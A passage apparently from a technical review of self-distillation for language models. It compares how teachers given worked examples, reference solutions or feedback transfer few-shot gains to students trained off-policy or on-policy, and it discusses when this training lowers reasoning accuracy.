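and with eight examples it is 99%. Direct fine-tuning recovered 48% and 67%. Self-distillation probably did better because it produced many more training texts. Four examples give direct fine-tuning only four answers to learn from, while a teacher can use the same four to answer as many practice questions as the developer likes.

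This is the most direct of the early tests, since Snell and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy before and after training and did not filter the student's training answers for correctness. Most of those answers were probably wrong, because the teacher got fewer than 30% of the test questions right.

However, the 0.3% starting score suggests that the untrained student usually failed to infer the task from its prompt, which gave the database description and then the question without asking for SQL. Adding an instruction to write SQL might have closed part of the gap without training. The examples also came from the same database as the test questions, so they may have supplied useful details about it.

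Snell and colleagues also used self-distillation when eight examples were too long to fit in the context window. The student kept four examples in its prompt, while the teacher saw a different random four of the eight each time. The student's accuracy rose from 14.2% (±0.8) to 16.2% (±0.6). The gain is small, but it shows how training on an average of teachers can combine more examples than fit in one prompt.

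Models do not always learn more from self-distillation than from ordinary fine-tuning. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on five tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B and a 3-billion-weight Ministral model. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the largest accuracy gains on most tasks, but it also lowered the models' scores on five general benchmarks more than self-distillation did. For the same gain on the new task, most self-distillation settings preserved more of the models' general abilities.

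The two results are compatible. Zuin and colleagues had a reference solution for every training problem. They showed these solutions to the teacher, but ordinary fine-tuning could also copy them directly. Snell and colleagues had only a handful of solved problems, so their teacher's ability to apply them to new questions mattered more. Distillation's advantage can disappear even with few examples. In Skianis and Likas's experiments, context distillation and three other gradient-based methods scored within two points of each other.

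### Choosing which answers to keep

Without a filter, the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers. A developer who has the correct answers can discard any of the teacher's answers that don't match. Otherwise, the developer can sample many answers to each problem from the teacher and keep those that reach the most common result. This majority vote comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which used it to choose a final answer and treated low agreement as a sign that the model was uncertain.

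| Teacher's answers to one problem | Kept without a filter | Kept by majority vote | Kept by known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, 20% agree on one wrong answer | 70% right | All right | All right |
| 30% right, 50% agree on one wrong answer | 30% right | All wrong | All right |
| None right | All wrong | All wrong | Nothing |

A filter changes the student's target. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, the target is 70% accuracy under plain imitation and 100% under either filter. The student can then become more accurate than its teacher, so its score after training no longer measures only what the examples contributed. *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that voting needs answers a program can compare exactly. Voting therefore suits arithmetic and multiple choice better than essays.

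In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ten worked examples with reasoning and had it answer the 9,741 training questions of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question. They kept the reasoning that led to the known correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and had the fine-tuned model answer the questions again. They repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

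The model learned nothing from questions it never got right. So for these questions, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, which works like a reference solution. They asked the model for reasoning that led to that answer, then deleted the hint before training.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot with chain of thought, before training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
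| Fine-tuned on correct answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR even without hints nearly doubled the 36.6% accuracy that the model reached with worked examples in its prompt. Closing the few-shot gap would only have brought the model up to that level, so most of the gain came from thousands of known answers and repeated rounds of training.

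Zelikman and colleagues did not report zero-shot accuracy separately. They got their best results by training with the worked examples in the prompt. When they left the examples out of training, CommonsenseQA accuracy was 60.9% without hints and 69.9% with hints.

Checking only the final answer also lets bad reasoning into the training data. A model that guesses among five options will be right about 20% of the time, whatever reasoning it writes. Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more training text by making the model's choice of tokens more random, but this made the trained models worse because the model more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning and then learned from it.

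In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2023) trained PaLM without known answers. They used few-shot chain-of-thought prompts to have PaLM write 32 answers to each training question, and kept those that agreed with the majority. They turned each kept answer into four training texts, two with examples (few-shot) and two without (zero-shot). One text in each pair included reasoning and the other did not.

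Training raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 73.5% when it answered each question once. Before training, it had needed a vote among dozens of answers per question to reach 74.4%. The two scores should be close, because the filter selected the winners of such votes as training data. With voting, the trained model scored 82.1%.

The model could also write its own training questions. When it trained on questions it had written from ten real examples, it scored 66.2%, compared with 73.5% when it trained on the full set of real questions. In another experiment, training on six benchmarks at once also raised the model's scores on benchmarks it had not trained on.

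These tests all included worked examples in the prompt, so they do not show whether the few-shot gap shrank. Huang and colleagues report a "zero-shot" score of 74.2% on GSM8K, but it comes from the model before self-training. The model first used "Let's think step by step" to write its own worked examples, then answered with those examples in its prompt and took a majority vote among its answers. That prompt was few-shot by the definition used here, even though no person wrote the examples.

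### Smaller models

In *SeCoKD*, Wang, Meinel and Yang (2024) tried to reduce the number of examples a model needs. They used Llama 2-7B, Llama 3-8B and Mistral-7B on six reasoning benchmarks, with 800 training questions and 200 test questions for each. The teacher's prompt contained eight worked examples. The student trained on the teacher's reasoning and answers, with either one example in its prompt or between one and four. The paper does not describe any filter for correct answers.

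With one example in the test prompt, Mistral-7B scored 28% on GSM8K, while its student, trained on prompts with one example, scored 60%. Wang and colleagues also tested the students with no examples and found larger gains, of about 30% on their summary figure. The students had trained only on prompts with examples, so what they learned carried over to prompts without them.

These scores are probably somewhat too high. Wang and colleagues saved several versions of each student during training and kept the one that did best on the 200 test questions, which favours versions that scored well by chance.

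Another problem is that the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning changed two things at once. The ordinary models learned from solutions from the benchmark or from GPT-3.5, and their training prompts always included all eight examples. When the self-distilled students did better zero-shot, the reason could have been the source of their solutions or having fewer examples in their training prompts.

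In *Self-Enhanced Reasoning Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to do without worked examples. GPT-2 models with 124 to 774 million weights usually answered questions directly but occasionally wrote some reasoning first. To find more of this reasoning, the researchers started answers from each of the five most likely first tokens and collected 25 answers per question.

They then discarded answers that were short or repetitive or that copied the question's format, along with text the model could predict too easily. These rules did not depend on whether the reasoning was correct. The researchers added the known answer to the end of each remaining text and trained the model on the result.

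The trained models wrote better reasoning more often, according to ratings by Llama-3-8B, but their accuracy was hardly better than guessing. Zero-shot, they scored between 20.7% and 23.1% on CommonsenseQA, where chance is 20%, and between 54.0% and 55.8% on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA. Self-training can teach a weak model to produce text that looks like reasoning without teaching it to solve many more problems.

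A large gain after self-distillation may not come from the worked examples. *PSD* (2026) cites Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation, a method that substantially improves a model's coding scores by fine-tuning it on samples of its own answers, with no outside teacher or reward. To find out what the examples added, a developer would have to train a second student in the same way on answers that the model wrote without seeing the examples. If both students improve by the same amount, the gain came from the training itself.

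## What changes when training uses the model's own zero-shot attempts?

When a student trains on its own zero-shot answers, the teacher can correct the mistakes the student makes. In most direct comparisons, students trained this way, called on-policy training, were more accurate and lost less of their general ability than students trained on the teacher's text. On-policy training also took more compute. Most of the teachers in these experiments saw a solution to the same problem the student was answering, so the gains are weak evidence about the few-shot gap. The test closest to few-shot prompting gave the teacher a worked example of a different problem, and the student still improved.

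### Why the teacher's text is not enough

For the cafeteria problem (23 apples, 20 used, 6 bought), an off-policy student might train on the teacher's answer "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9." After training, the student may still begin with "23 + 20 = 43". Its next words depend on that mistake, but none of its training texts showed how to continue from it.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace this problem to earlier work on imitation learning by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. If a learner goes wrong with probability ε at each of T steps, its total error can grow as fast as εT². For example, a learner that has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers will spend an average of about 5 of 100 steps off course, but about 19 of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course. If it always recovered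 after one bad step, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

Training on the student's own text gives it practice at recovering from its own mistakes. This works only if the teacher can recover from them too, and Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can give bad guidance after a wrong step.

### The training loop

Here the solved tennis ball problem is again the only worked example, and the student's answer is invented.

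| Step | What happens to the apple problem |
|---|---|
| 1. Attempt | The student sees only the apple problem and writes "23 + 20 = 43, and 43 + 6 = 49." |
| 2. Score | The teacher reads the tennis solution, the apple problem and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but one pass through the text gives its probabilities at every token of the answer. |
| 3. Compare | After "23", the teacher gives "+" a much lower probability than the student did. |
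| 4. Update | Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. |
| 5. Repeat | The updated student attempts the next problem. |

Nobody has to mark the answer. Write x for the bare problem, c for the extra material, y for the student's answer and y_before for the part of it before token t. With π for the teacher and π_θ for the student, the loss is

L(θ) = average over the student's answers y of (1/|y|) Σ D(π(·|x, c, y_before), π_θ(·|x, y_before))

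where the sum runs over the |y| tokens of the answer, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, usually by KL divergence. Off-policy training can use the same formula with answers from the teacher.

The loss can also be read as a reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show that one version of this training is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which each token earns

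r_t = log π(y_t | x, c, y_before) − log π_θ(y_t | x, y_before)

Suppose that after "23" the student gives "+" a probability of 0.6 and "−" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The reward is log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79 for writing "+" and log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 for writing "−". The student's average reward is 0.6 × (−1.79) + 0.4 × 0.81 = −0.75. This is the negative of the KL divergence from student to teacher, so raising the average reward brings the two distributions closer.

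Standard reinforcement learning on such problems gives the whole answer one reward, which applies equally to its good and bad steps. Here each token gets its own reward, but that reward measures agreement with the teacher rather than correctness.

A developer can either score only the token that the student wrote or compare the probabilities of all possible tokens. Song and Zheng explain that scoring only the written token gives little help to a good token that the student almost never writes. A penalty on "+", for example, raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities that the student already gives them.

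*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options with Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics. The student solved 84.1% of the problems in one set in at least one of eight attempts after training on all the probabilities, and 82.1% after training on the written tokens alone. On another set, the figures were 60.0% and 57.3%. Comparing all the probabilities takes more memory.

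If the teacher is always the latest version of the student with extra material in its prompt, small errors can feed back into training and grow. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) compared three teachers on programming problems. The student reached 36.1% with a constantly updated teacher, 48.8% with a frozen one, and 49.3% with one whose weights were a slow-moving average of the student's.

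### Forward or reverse KL?

Forward KL takes the teacher's distribution as its first argument, as the off-policy loss did, and heavily penalises a student that rarely gives answers the teacher often gives. Reverse KL swaps the order and heavily penalises a student that often gives answers the teacher rarely would. The choice matters only when the student cannot fully match the teacher.

Suppose the teacher uses two good methods equally often and gives a muddled answer 1% of the time. Training can produce either of two students.

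| Model | Method A | Method B | Muddled answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Student that settles on one method | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Student that spreads its answers | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.46 | 1.18 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that still uses both methods, even though 40% of its answers are muddled, while reverse KL is lower for the student that rarely gives muddled answers but has nearly dropped a good method.

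Reverse KL has not always worked better, although this seems to be a good reason to use it. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, which had scored 36.7% on the 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. After 50 updates, it scored 43.9% with forward KL and 37.5% with reverse KL; after 100, it scored 41.1% and 35.0%. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with reverse KL but also got their best results with forward KL. Hübotter and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two, but it barely improved Zhao and colleagues' model. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so these comparisons do not show which direction is better in general.

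The choice of KL direction is separate from the choice of which model generates the training text, so training with forward KL on the student's own answers is still on-policy.

### Learning from expert demonstrations

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method from Shenfeld and colleagues, is meant for developers who have expert answers but no automatic way to grade new ones. The teacher's prompt contains the question, an expert's answer to it, and a request to respond in its own way, while the student's prompt contains only the question.

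One test used ToolAlpaca, a dataset in which the model reads a description of a software tool and a user's request, then must write the correct command. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 42% right without a demonstration and 100% with one.

That 100% is not a few-shot score, because the demonstration was a reference solution to the same request the model had to answer. Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's answers and found valid reasoning in all of them. But a model can write valid reasoning towards an answer already in its prompt, so the 100% doesn't estimate the model's ability either. After training, the student answered 70.6% of new requests correctly without a demonstration.

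The demonstration also changed the model's behaviour less than ordinary fine-tuning did. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, against 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations. Training towards a closer target should disturb fewer of the model's other abilities. To check this, Shenfeld and colleagues tested each trained model on six general benchmarks, on which the original model averaged 65.5%.

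| New task | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | SDFT | General average after ordinary fine-tuning | General average after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

To test whether the better target alone explains these gains, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students off-policy on text from the same teacher. On tool use, these students did better than the model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, but consistently worse than the on-policy student. Training on the student's own answers therefore accounted for part of the gains.

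SDFT depends on the model's ability to learn from a demonstration in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did worse with SDFT than with ordinary fine-tuning, while the 7-billion-parameter model did 4 points better and the 14-billion-parameter model did 7 points better.

SDFT also helped a reasoning model learn from answers that showed no reasoning. Before training, Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2% on the medical questions and averaged 4,612 tokens per answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on short expert answers cut the score to 23.5% and the length to 3,273 tokens. SDFT raised the score to 43.7% and reduced the length only to 4,180 tokens. The teacher came from the same model, so it still reasoned at length after reading a short demonstration.

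In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues used SDFT to teach a model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. The teacher's prompt contained both a Wikipedia article and the correct answer. SDFT raised the share of answers with every detail right from 0 to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 80%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and ordinary fine-tuning 80%. A large zero-shot gain after self-distillation can therefore come from new information in the teacher's prompt rather than from knowledge the original model already had.

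SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student generates new answers throughout training. The student also learned to use phrases that made sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", even though the student's own prompt contained no text. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss largely stopped this, though Shenfeld and colleagues call it a heuristic fix.

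Turning a non-reasoning model into one that writes out a chain of thought also proved difficult. This may be because on-policy training can adjust only the kinds of answers that the student already produces. If the student always answers in one line, the teacher never scores a long solution.

### Why on-policy training learns slowly

*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on new Wikipedia facts with Qwen3-4B. Off-policy training reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth of the training tokens that on-policy training needed, but on-policy training ended at a higher score.

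Progress seems to be slow because the teacher's predictions start to match the student's too soon. In one example, both models begin their answer to a question about a company's marketing team with "Marketing team is". The teacher, which is given a memo about the company, would go on to describe the team's leadership, but the student continues with a generic description. Once that description is in the teacher's context, the teacher mostly predicts more of the same, and the memo no longer makes much difference.

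On science questions, the teacher and student disagreed on average 3.3 times as much in the first quarter of an answer as in the last quarter. Zhao and colleagues had noticed something similar in mathematics, where letting the student write 4,096 tokens per attempt during training was not consistently better than stopping it at 1,024.

Talaei and colleagues therefore use both models to generate the training text. The student generates each token unless the two models' probabilities differ by more than a set threshold, in which case the teacher generates it. On three tasks, this nearly matched on-policy accuracy with 38% to 69% fewer training tokens.

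Shared writing also reduced forgetting in a test with Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions. The model's average score on six general benchmarks fell by 1.4 points with shared writing, 4.5 with on-policy training and 6.6 with off-policy training. Shenfeld and colleagues reported a fall of only 1.0 point after on-policy training of the same model on chemistry, so forgetting depends on the training settings as well as on who writes the text.

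### Teachers that see solutions, errors or marks

Zhao and colleagues showed the teacher a reference solution from a mathematics dataset. They trained three Qwen3 models for 100 updates and averaged their accuracy over three competitions.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions | On-policy, after 100 updates | On-policy, best scores during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
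| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

The gains for the two larger models were small, and the scores in the last column are probably too high because each is the best of several test scores. Ordinary fine-tuning made all three models worse. Zhao and colleagues think this happened because the concise reference solutions taught the models to reason more briefly.

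The method may also be fragile. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested it on mathematics and programming with models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The models improved only in a narrow range of settings. In other settings, they wrote longer answers without getting better, or became worse.

Hübotter and colleagues added feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from a failed program, to the teacher's prompt. In a simple example, the student had to write a program that listed the numbers from 1 to n. Given the feedback "Don't include n", the teacher gave low probabilities to the few tokens that set the end of the list and left most other tokens' probabilities about the same.

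If the student had already solved the same problem in another attempt, the teacher also saw that solution, which served as a reference solution. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 131 recent programming problems rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 42.7% after off-policy training on the teacher's successful answers and 41.2% after standard reinforcement learning.

The student can end up better than the teacher was at the start. In another of their tests, the teacher solved 42.5% of the problems before training, with error messages and earlier solutions in its prompt. After training, the student solved 48.3% from the problem alone. The teacher had also improved, because it shared in the student's training. The student can therefore recover more than 100% of the initial gap.

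In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher less information. The teacher received the student's whole attempt, followed by a sentence that revealed whether the answer was right. The two models they tested were poor at revising their answers with such a hint, so the researchers first fine-tuned each one on about 6,000 successful revisions of its own answers before starting on-policy training.

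Across eight mathematics and programming benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average rose from 49.8% to 57.6% after fine-tuning and to 60.3% after the on-policy stage. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's rose from 41.1% to 50.3% and then 51.5%. Most of the gain came before on-policy training began. The on-policy stage also cut the length of answers by about half, which may have been its main benefit.

### Reusable advice in the teacher's prompt

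Like few-shot prompts, the teacher prompts in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had to help with problems their author had never seen. In one set of experiments, a model solved up to 30 problems and wrote general lessons from its solutions, without knowing whether those solutions were right. One lesson was that remainders often repeat in a cycle, which can shorten a long calculation. The teacher then saw these lessons before each new problem. In other experiments, it saw a fixed set of instructions for answering medical questions or spotting harmful statements.

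For the mathematics problems and games below, Ye and colleagues chose the lessons that worked best on separate problems. Frozen Lake is a puzzle about crossing a grid, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box.

| Model and task | Bare prompt | Advice in the prompt | Off-policy student, bare prompt | On-policy student, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
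| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Sokoban | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful statements | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |

If the advice had been worked examples, the gap recovered on mathematics would be

(80.9 − 75.0) / (79.0 − 75.0) = 148%

Ye and colleagues suggest that the students outperformed the prompted model because they also trained on thousands of problems. Another likely reason is that, for mathematics and the games, the researchers saved a version of the student every two updates and kept the one with the best test score.

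The advantage over off-policy training is also less certain than the table suggests. The off-policy students used forward KL and the on-policy students used reverse KL, so the comparison changed both the source of the training attempts and the loss. Each game had only 128 test puzzles, so the 2.3-point difference on Sokoban is three puzzles.

Ye and colleagues also put the earlier problems and the model's own full solutions in the prompt, which is few-shot prompting with unchecked examples. This lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics from 75.1% to 70.5%, while the lessons raised it to 77.4%. Training a student to imitate the model with those examples in its prompt would probably have made the student worse. Developers should therefore check that the extra material helps before they train on it.

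*Latent On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) retrieves successful attempts at similar tasks and trains a small network to compress them into numbers, which the teacher takes as input in place of text. This avoids having to choose the wording of the extra material by hand.

### A worked example of a different problem

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, came closest to testing on-policy training for the few-shot gap. They modified Zhao and colleagues' method by replacing the reference solution in the teacher's prompt with a different problem and its solution from the same mathematics dataset. The prompt described this example as neither a solution nor a hint for the problem being solved. The scores below are averages over three competitions with 30 problems each.

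| Model | Before training | Teacher saw the reference solution | Teacher saw a worked example | Teacher saw nothing extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9% | 40.5% | 41.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7% | 23.1% | 26.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% | Not reported |

The worked example did at least as well as the reference solution on average, so the teacher did not need the answer to the student's problem. For the 1.7B model, the teacher did not need the worked example either. In that set-up, the teacher used Qwen3's "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning, and the student did not. The gain may have come from this difference. When Ichihara and colleagues put both in thinking mode and gave the teacher the reference solution, the improvement on the 2024 AIME disappeared.

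The two larger models started with lower scores than the smallest one because thinking mode was off for both teacher and student. To find out what made a worked example useful, Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with several kinds of extra material.

| Extra material in the teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One algebra example with an error that changed its answer | 29.6% |
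| The same example, solved correctly | 28.5% |
| A different mathematics example each time | 26.1% |
| The correct algebra example with a much longer solution | 26.0% |
| No training | 18.7% |
| Physics examples | 15.9% |
| The final answer to the student's own problem | 15.3% |
| An example that solved 1 + 1 | 4.3% |

An example with a wrong solution worked about as well as one with a correct solution, much as random labels often did in Min and colleagues' experiments. The example probably influenced how the teacher predicted a solution would be written, not which facts it used. But training with physics examples or a trivial sum lowered the student's accuracy, so not every solved problem works as an example.

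The loss makes the results harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found that stylistic words, such as those linking steps of reasoning, could dominate training, so they capped how much any one token could add to the forward KL. Ichihara and colleagues kept the cap and set it at 0.000001 for the 4B model.

Suppose the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. They contribute −0.091 and +0.112 to the KL, for a total of about 0.02. The cap removes nearly all of the positive part but leaves the negative part, so the total becomes about −0.09. A perfect match would give a higher loss of 0. The capped loss can therefore fall as the student moves away from the teacher. This might be why the 4B model was ruined by training with no extra material, where the teacher and student should have agreed from the start. It also means that some of the gains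 may not come from imitating the teacher.

Each result comes from a single training run, and the main comparison did not include the untrained model's score with a worked example in its prompt. Without that score, nobody can calculate the few-shot gap or how much of it the training closed.

Ichihara and colleagues examined which problems the students improved on. The untrained 1.7B model failed all 48 attempts at 22 of the 90 problems. After training with worked examples, the student answered those problems correctly in only three of 1,056 attempts, so nearly all its gains were on problems that the model could already solve sometimes. The untrained 4B model failed every attempt at 45 problems, and its student solved those in about 7% of attempts. The untrained model may have been able to solve some of them occasionally, because 48 failures do not rule out a small chance of success.

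## When does self-distillation fail to close the gap?

Self-distillation can make a model less accurate. In the best-documented failure, the teacher sees the solution to the same problem the student is given. The student copies the teacher's confidence without knowing the solution, and it catches fewer of its own mistakes. Training can also pass on the teacher's errors, help only under the conditions used in training, or raise accuracy for reasons that have little to do with worked examples. Most of the evidence comes from teachers that saw reference solutions, so it applies only partly to few-shot prompts.

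### When the teacher sees the solution

Hübotter and colleagues' on-policy method made answers to chemistry questions shorter and more accurate. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the method to mathematics, where it also made answers shorter but reduced their accuracy.

To find out why, they looked at how putting a solution in the prompt changes what a model writes. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and 100 problems that it solved between an eighth and half of the time. In each answer, they counted the occurrences of ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

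| Extra material in the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution's final write-up, without the reasoning before it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model had written after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written unaided, and separately on 800 correct answers it had written with the full solution in its prompt.

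| Benchmark | Before training | After training on unaided answers | After training on aided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 (an easier competition) | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Every training answer was correct, so a filter that discards wrong answers could not have prevented this.

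The teacher can be confident because it has the solution, but a student that copies the teacher and skips checking its answers loses far more accuracy than the teacher does. Suppose that checking finds and fixes half of all mistakes. It then adds only 1 percentage point for a teacher whose first attempt is right 98% of the time, but 30 points for a student whose first attempt is right 40% of the time.

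One AIME 2024 problem shows the effect. The task is to count the ways to put a digit in each cell of a grid with two rows and three columns so that the rows, read as three-digit numbers, add up to 999 and the columns, read downwards as two-digit numbers, add up to 99.

The first condition forces the two digits in each column to add up to 9, which leaves 10 choices per column and 1,000 grids. The second condition rules out most of them. If the top digits add up to t, the bottom digits add up to 27 − t, so

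10t + (27 − t) = 99

and t = 8. Only 45 grids have top digits that add up to 8.

After on-policy self-distillation, the model answered 1,000. It had worked out that the top digits must add up to 8, but didn't use this when counting the grids. It then checked only the sample grid printed in the problem, which meets both conditions. Checking a grid with 999 above 000 would have exposed the mistake, because its columns add up to 270. A version of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tried several other grids and answered 45. The researchers picked this pair of answers as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

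The benchmark scores are stronger evidence. On-policy training on about 14,000 mathematics problems lowered the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while reinforcement learning raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. With thinking mode on, self-distillation lowered accuracy by 12% for Qwen3-8B and 46% for Qwen3-1.7B.

To test whether the lack of expressed doubt was a cause of the lower accuracy, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during reinforcement learning. Answers became shorter and less accurate, but accuracy fell less than it did with self-distillation.

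An earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), reports a similar loss even though the models were not shown any solutions. The researchers told two models to reason without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each on 800 of its own correct answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.7% to 3.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The test has only 30 problems, so these are drops of two and four problems, respectively.

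This matters for few-shot teachers because worked examples usually contain short solutions with no false starts. A teacher that copies the examples' tone might pass that tone on to the student, even though the teacher was never given the answer.

### Why the same method helped in chemistry

Kim and colleagues think the difference comes from how varied the problems were. The chemistry questions were of only six types, and the test used the same six. One of Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiments used the same 131 problems for training and testing. A model that keeps seeing the same few kinds of problem can skip much of its checking.

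In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained with thinking mode off on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. But accuracy on new problems fell, and fell further with fewer training problems.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri et al., 2026) reports that average accuracy on three competitions fell by between 0.8 and 6.4 points in all five reasoning models trained with full mathematics solutions in the teacher's prompt. In a control experiment, Qwen3-1.7B learned from the larger Qwen3-8B. Its score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher's prompt contained only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the prompt also contained the solution.

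### Can a developer prevent the damage?

The attempted remedies have mostly limited the damage without producing a gain.

- **Asking the teacher to express uncertainty.** In Kim and colleagues' test, this raised the number of doubt words from 8.8 to 31.4 per answer, still far below the unaided 182.5. The student's accuracy still fell substantially.
- **Giving the teacher less.** Students lost less when the teacher saw only the solution's final write-up, or, in Kaur and colleagues' experiments, only the final answer.
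- **Freezing the teacher.** A teacher that slowly followed the student became more and more confident, which made the losses worse. Hübotter and colleagues had found a slow-moving teacher about as good as a frozen one on programming problems, so this may depend on the task.
- **Turning off thinking mode during training.** Qwen3-4B then kept its score with thinking on (59.0%, compared with 59.1% before training), whereas training with thinking on cut it to 53.2%.

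The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) argues that the harm comes from the kind of information the teacher sees rather than from self-distillation itself. If so, worked examples of other problems should be safer than reference solutions, though perhaps not completely safe. When Ichihara and colleagues gave the teacher such examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 49.9% to 55.4% after 100 updates but dropped back to 51.4% after 400, for reasons they did not establish.

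### When the gain has another cause

In the same August 2026 study, Qwen3-1.7B improved almost as much when its teacher's prompt contained nothing extra as when it contained a worked example.

*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison with 384 test problems. As in the earlier study, the teacher had thinking mode on and the student wrote its training answers with it off, so the student could learn from that difference alone. These are Qwen3-1.7B's gains after 100 updates.

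| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.8 |
| The answer to a different problem | +1.7 |
| The correct answer | +2.4 |
| The complete reasoning | +2.4 |
| A polished solution | +3.1 |

Even the polished solution's advantage over no extra material was not statistically significant after correcting for the comparison of six kinds of material. The clearest benefit was in another model, SmolLM3-3B, where the complete reasoning added 2.0 points after 50 updates. By 100 updates, every version of that model in the comparison had fallen below its starting score.

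When Ichihara and colleagues turned off thinking mode for both teacher and student, worked examples did make a difference, although an unusual loss function makes those results hard to interpret. The topic of the examples seemed to matter little. Qwen3-4B scored 56.6% on new algebra problems before training. After training on algebra problems, it scored 57.4% when its teacher's prompt contained algebra examples and 59.1% when the prompt contained geometry examples, a difference of one test problem.

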